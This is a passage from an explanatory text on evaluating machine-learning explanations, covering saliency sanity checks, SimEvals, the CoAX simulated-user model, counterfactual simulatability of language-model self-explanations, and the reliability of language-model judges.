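People's preferences are good evidence of whether they will use an explanation. An analyst who dislikes a list of reasons will probably stop reading it, however accurate it is. Ratings can also show when an explanation takes too much effort or has a confusing format. In a pilot for Stefanowski's survey, for example, the explainers' different formats confused people, and the final version used the same format for all of them.

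Preference cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people see only what is on the screen. Suppose two fraud models both give a payment a score of 560, one because of a mismatched address and the other because of the seconds in the timestamp. Analysts shown an explanation that attributes the score to the address will like it equally well for either model, although it is true of only the first. More raters or a better scale would not help, because they would see the same screen in both cases.

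This problem also occurs with real explainers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods depended on neither the model nor its training data. They compared such methods to edge detection, which can produce a convincing outline of a dog without any model. A simple check is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. Researchers can run this check first and ask people to choose only among the explainers that pass.

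## Simulated users and language models as judges of explanations

Checks such as randomising a network's weights can rule out some explainers, but researchers are usually left with more candidates than they can test on people. In the second fraud experiment, testing each explainer took the analysts about six hours of reviewing. At that rate, testing ten explainers with five settings each would take around 300 hours, and the merchant had only three analysts. Some researchers therefore use software in place of people for part of the testing. They then need to check that the software ranks explainers in the same order as tests on people would, and that it uses the explanation instead of finding the answer some other way.

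### A program in the user's place

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals, which train a separate program for each explainer. The researchers first choose a question that users would have to answer. They collect many examples of what a user would see, such as the case, the model's output and the explanation, and pair each with the right answer. Each program is trained on some of these examples and tested on the rest. If the program for one explainer does much better than the program for another, the first explainer's output contains more information about the question.

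One task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The researchers compared the programs with online workers, 20 per study arm, who practised on 15 cases and were then tested on 15 more.

| Explanation | Program's accuracy | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM (a curve for each feature) | 63.5% | 45.7% |
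| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME suits this question because its coefficients describe how the output changes near the case. SHAP contributions are relative to the average case, so a positive contribution does not mean that increasing the feature further would raise the output. The ranking changed when the question was whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. Both programs and workers then did best with SHAP and GAM, and workers with LIME did no better than guessing.

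A third comparison, with Hase and Bansal's experiment, is less convincing. Chen, Johnson and colleagues label it forward simulation, but the human result they cite for LIME (81.9%, against 70.7% without explanations) seems to also include counterfactual simulation. LIME had no significant effect in forward simulation alone.

The programs' accuracy poorly predicts how well people will do, as the 30-point gap for LIME shows. SimEvals are also poorly suited to finding misleading explanations. A person may take a positive SHAP contribution to mean that a higher feature value gives a higher output, but a program that learns from the right answers will drop that rule if it fails. The researchers therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explainers to test on people, not to replace those tests.

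### Simulated fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied SimEvals to the second fraud experiment. For each arm, they trained a program on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500. Regret was 9.7% with only the payment and the score, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter added, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME. No explainer was significantly better than the score alone, which was also the result with the real analysts. But the 90% confidence interval for the score alone ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, so both experiments could easily have missed a useful improvement.

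The simulation helps explain why LIME had the highest regret in the original experiment. Each arm used different payments, and the fraud model by itself had a regret of 16.4% on LIME's payments, compared with 10.2% to 13.3% on the others. LIME's arm probably contained harder payments, or ones on which mistakes cost more.

The programs did not reproduce the analysts' decisions. Martin and colleagues measured how well each program's output separated the payments that analysts declined from those they approved, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The programs scored 0.68 to 0.73, and the fraud model's own score separated the payments just as well.

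Simulation also let the researchers test a new screen with little effort. They hid the payment details and gave the programs only the score and the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME, which repeats the same few features. A shorter screen with TreeInterpreter might therefore save time without losing much information, but only a test with analysts could show whether they would work well without the details.

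### How people read attributions

Rong and colleagues argue that better simulations will need to model how people think. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, attempted this for forward simulation. They began by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's labels for cases with five features, such as the alcohol and pH of a wine. The students worked with attributions, with *importance scores*, which show how much a feature mattered but not in which direction, or with no explanation. They used four strategies:

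- *Sensitive features:* pick a few features that seem to matter in general and ignore the others. Students did this without explanations, and some went back to it when explanations confused them.
- *Salient features:* find the features with the highest scores in this case, then recall earlier cases with similar values.
- *Attribution sum:* add up the evidence for each label. With importance scores, students first had to remember which label each feature usually supported.
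- *Importance categorisation:* look for patterns in the scores and ignore the features' values. One student expected the first type of wine whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol. This is unreliable because a feature can be important for either label.

Everyone who saw attributions added them up. This works well, but SHAP contributions almost reveal the answer, so accurate predictions made while viewing attributions may show little more than that people can compare the total length of two sets of bars.

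### Memory in the model

CoAX represents a person as someone who compares each new case with remembered ones. The weight of a remembered case is

S = e^(−αd) × Δt^(−λ)

where *d* is its distance from the new case, Δt is the time since the person saw it, α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and λ sets how quickly it falls with time. The researchers fixed λ at 0.5, a value from earlier research on memory. If Δt^(−λ) falls too low, the model treats the case as forgotten. The probability that the person chooses a label is that label's share of the total weight.

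Suppose someone remembers two wines. The AI labelled the first "high quality", and it is very similar to the new wine (*d* = 0.1), but the person saw it 16 trials ago. The AI labelled the second "low quality", and it is less similar (*d* = 0.5), but the person saw it only four trials ago. If α is 2, the weights are 0.205 and 0.184, so the person has a 53% probability of choosing "high quality".

For sensitive features, CoAX calculates the distance from the same few features every time. For salient features, it uses those with the highest scores in the current explanation, and for importance categorisation it compares the scores themselves. Attribution sum has its own formula:

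P(label 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ Σ aᵣyᵣ))

Here *aᵣ* is the importance of feature *r*, *yᵣ* is +1 if the feature supports label 1 and −1 if it supports label 2, and ζ sets how strongly the person responds to the total. Attributions show the direction *yᵣ* on the screen, but importance scores don't, so the model estimates it from remembered cases. CoAX also allows for people who answer at random.

### How closely does CoAX match people?

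The main study had 335 online participants, after the researchers excluded another 165 who failed a comprehension test. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases, then predicted the AI's labels for 18 cases with explanations and 18 without. People who had practised with explanations generally did better even when the explanations were removed, though the details varied between datasets.

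Software then searched for the strategy and settings that best matched each person's answers. When importance scores were visible, the attribution sum strategy was the best match for 37–39% of participants, depending on the dataset. The sensitive features strategy was the best match for another 22–35%, which suggests that these participants ignored the explanation. About 14% of all participants seemed to answer at random.

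The researchers compared CoAX with three ordinary machine learning programs: a decision tree, a small neural network and a method that copies the labels of the nearest known cases. They measured *log loss*, which is lower when a simulated user gives a higher probability to the person's actual answer. A coin flip scores 0.69. They also calculated the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which penalises adjustable settings because these make any model fit better:

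BIC = k ln n + 2nL

where *k* is the number of settings, *n* is the number of answers (18) and *L* is the average log loss. Lower is again better.

| Display | Log loss, best rival | Log loss, CoAX | BIC, best rival | BIC, CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.58 | 0.47 | 26.7 | 26.0 |
| Importance scores | 0.59 | 0.38 | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Attributions | 0.43 | 0.31 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the lowest log loss with all three displays. With attributions, it gives a typical probability of about 73% to the person's actual answer, compared with 65% for the best other model. But CoAX was fitted directly to each person's answers, whereas the other models mostly learned from the AI's labels and had only their general settings adjusted to each person.

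By BIC, CoAX is slightly ahead with the first two displays and clearly behind with attributions, although the paper's table marks it as best there too. A simulated user that flips a coin has no settings to fit and would have a BIC of 25.0, better than CoAX's average in every row. Eighteen answers are too few to justify fitting several settings to each person.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.988 between the average accuracy of simulated and real participants. The simulated participants' strategies and settings came from the same people's answers, which makes this result less impressive. A harder test would be to predict how people respond to a display not used in the fitting.

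CoAX is more useful for suggesting such tests. In one virtual experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the number of features from one to nine. More features made simulated participants less accurate without explanations but more accurate with attributions. They present this result as a hypothesis for a user study.

### Predicting a language model from its own words

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which have no numerical contributions to add up. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by *counterfactual simulatability*, a version of counterfactual simulation in which people use the explanation to predict the model's answer to a related question. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and a BLT contains pork. A reader would expect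 it to say that pork belly is also hard to get there, but it gave the opposite answer.

For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, language models wrote ten related questions. Online workers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each. Among the questions with an implied answer, *precision* is the share on which the model being explained gave that answer, and *generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions. If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%.

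GPT-4's precision was 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it justified its answer afterwards. Even on questions that the explanation seemed to settle, readers would have been wrong nearly one time in five. The study didn't include a comparison without explanations, so it doesn't show how many answers people would have guessed correctly anyway.

Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was. The researchers conclude that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more informative. Their evidence supports this warning but doesn't rule out a modest relationship, because each precision figure is based on about six questions, so its margin of error is too wide for a weak correlation to show clearly.

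The researchers also tried replacing the workers with GPT-4, which agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and the workers, and 0.50 among the workers. In a second task, choosing between two replies to an online post, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27, so agreement was not very high in either case.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* had language models predict a model's answers first without explanations and then with them. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points. A stronger judge gained only about 15 points because it already predicted well without them.

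The choice of simulator can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators of different strengths to test models before and after extra training. The original models' explanations did not help the simulators, while the trained models' explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because these explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

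### Getting the answer without the explanation

Language models can also predict another model's output by solving the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers gave to news articles, film reviews and short biographies. The classifiers were wrong on half the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored over 70% when they were given only the task and the label names, without any of the classifiers' outputs. To score that high, they had to make many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

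Explanations raised these scores only slightly, and good ones did not necessarily help more than poor ones. The simulator scored 71.2% with an explainer that linked the label "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and the same with one that linked it to "scholarship" and "professor".

One remedy is to replace the label names with codes such as "Class_0", but this creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues wrote an explanation that gave only the real name behind each code, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It beat every real explainer, though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including it in every such test, much as a user study includes a placebo.

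The simulators in this study were fairly small and did not reason before answering. Larger ones might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them. Poché and colleagues therefore suggest using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, including more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and testing several simulators and reporting each one's results separately.

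### A judge with nine criteria

Researchers can also ask a language model to rate explanations directly. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four models classify images and explain their choices in formats ranging from plain sentences to formal logic. A version of GPT-5 then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

To check the judge, three researchers scored 192 of the 4,608 explanations, with two researchers per explanation. The table shows the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the average of the two human scores. The last column shows the judge's correlation with a second language model, Qwen, which scored a larger set.

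| Criterion | Judge and researchers | Judge and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions all important parts of the image | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Easy to understand | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Separates the chosen class from the others | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Logically coherent | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Specific | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Concise | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Makes no false claims about the image | 0.38 | 0.34 |
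| Counts things correctly | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues use a correlation of 0.60 as the threshold for substantial agreement, and six criteria pass it. But the sample mixed all the formats, and the judge scored formal logic far lower than the others on those six criteria. For following the instructions, for example, formal logic averaged 3.05 and the other formats at least 4.43. The correlations could be high mainly because both the judge and the researchers gave formal logic low scores. Correlations within each format would show whether the judge can also distinguish good plain-language explanations from poor ones.

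The researchers attribute the low agreement on false claims and conciseness to a lack of variation, since most explanations scored close to 5. This may be true, but a judge used to find the few explanations with false claims has to work when most explanations score well. The researchers also do not report how well the three human raters agreed with one another, and one rater gave consistently higher scores. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.66 is close to the best a judge could achieve.

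### Checking the scores by hand

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) studied how people find faults in such scores. They interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, and those from industry said automated judges were almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text. The team then built an interactive view of explanations that a vision-language model wrote for its answers to questions about images. Each explanation had three automated scores: how many of its claims the image supported, how well it favoured the chosen answer over the alternatives, and how many relevant objects it mentioned.

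Sixteen people with machine learning experience, 12 of them PhD students, used both this view and a spreadsheet-style one. They had ten minutes with each to find poor explanations or doubtful scores. The order and the datasets varied between participants.

| | Interactive view | Spreadsheet | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible problems found | 2.44 | 1.69 | 0.04 |
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 | 0.31 |
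| Understood explanation quality (median of 7) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.015 |
| Understood how well the scores worked (median of 7) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.011 |

Ratings of efficiency, transparency of the scores and trust in them did not differ significantly, and the spreadsheet had a slightly higher usability score. Participants found more possible problems when using the interactive view, but nobody checked whether the problems were real. This difference is only just significant, and the true difference could be close to zero. Hossain and colleagues expect the difference to grow as people get used to the view, but their ten-minute sessions were too short to test this.

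The faults found in the scores are useful whichever view is better. In one example, an explanation got a perfect score for relevant objects because it mentioned both a cow and a sheep, even though it wrongly called their relationship symbiotic instead of competitive. Another score is calculated by hiding the possible answers in the explanation, then checking which answer it supports. When the question was about the colour of a shirt, this removed the colours and left almost nothing to check.

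### Fluent text and inherited faults

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a judge that rewards good writing will overrate their explanations. Prediction tasks offer some protection. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting explanations in more fluent language did not necessarily help a language model predict another model's answers. A single overall rating offers no such protection, but separate criteria can help. The judge used by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues gave plain-language explanations an average of 4.95 for being easy to understand but 3.69 for separating the chosen class from the others.

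Researchers could test a judge for this bias by rewriting explanations without changing their content. If the scores rise, the judge is rewarding style. They could also replace a correct reason with a false one while keeping the style, which should lower the scores.

Even a judge that agrees with human ratings can be wrong, because it repeats the raters' mistakes. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people assessing meals preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. A judge that matched their preferences would have picked those explanations too.

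Researchers can avoid this by comparing a judge with people's performance instead of their ratings. They would test a few explainers on people, check that the judge ranks those explainers in the same order as people's decisions do, and only then use the judge to screen the rest. Chen, Johnson and colleagues made this kind of comparison for SimEvals, whereas Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues compared their judge only with ratings.
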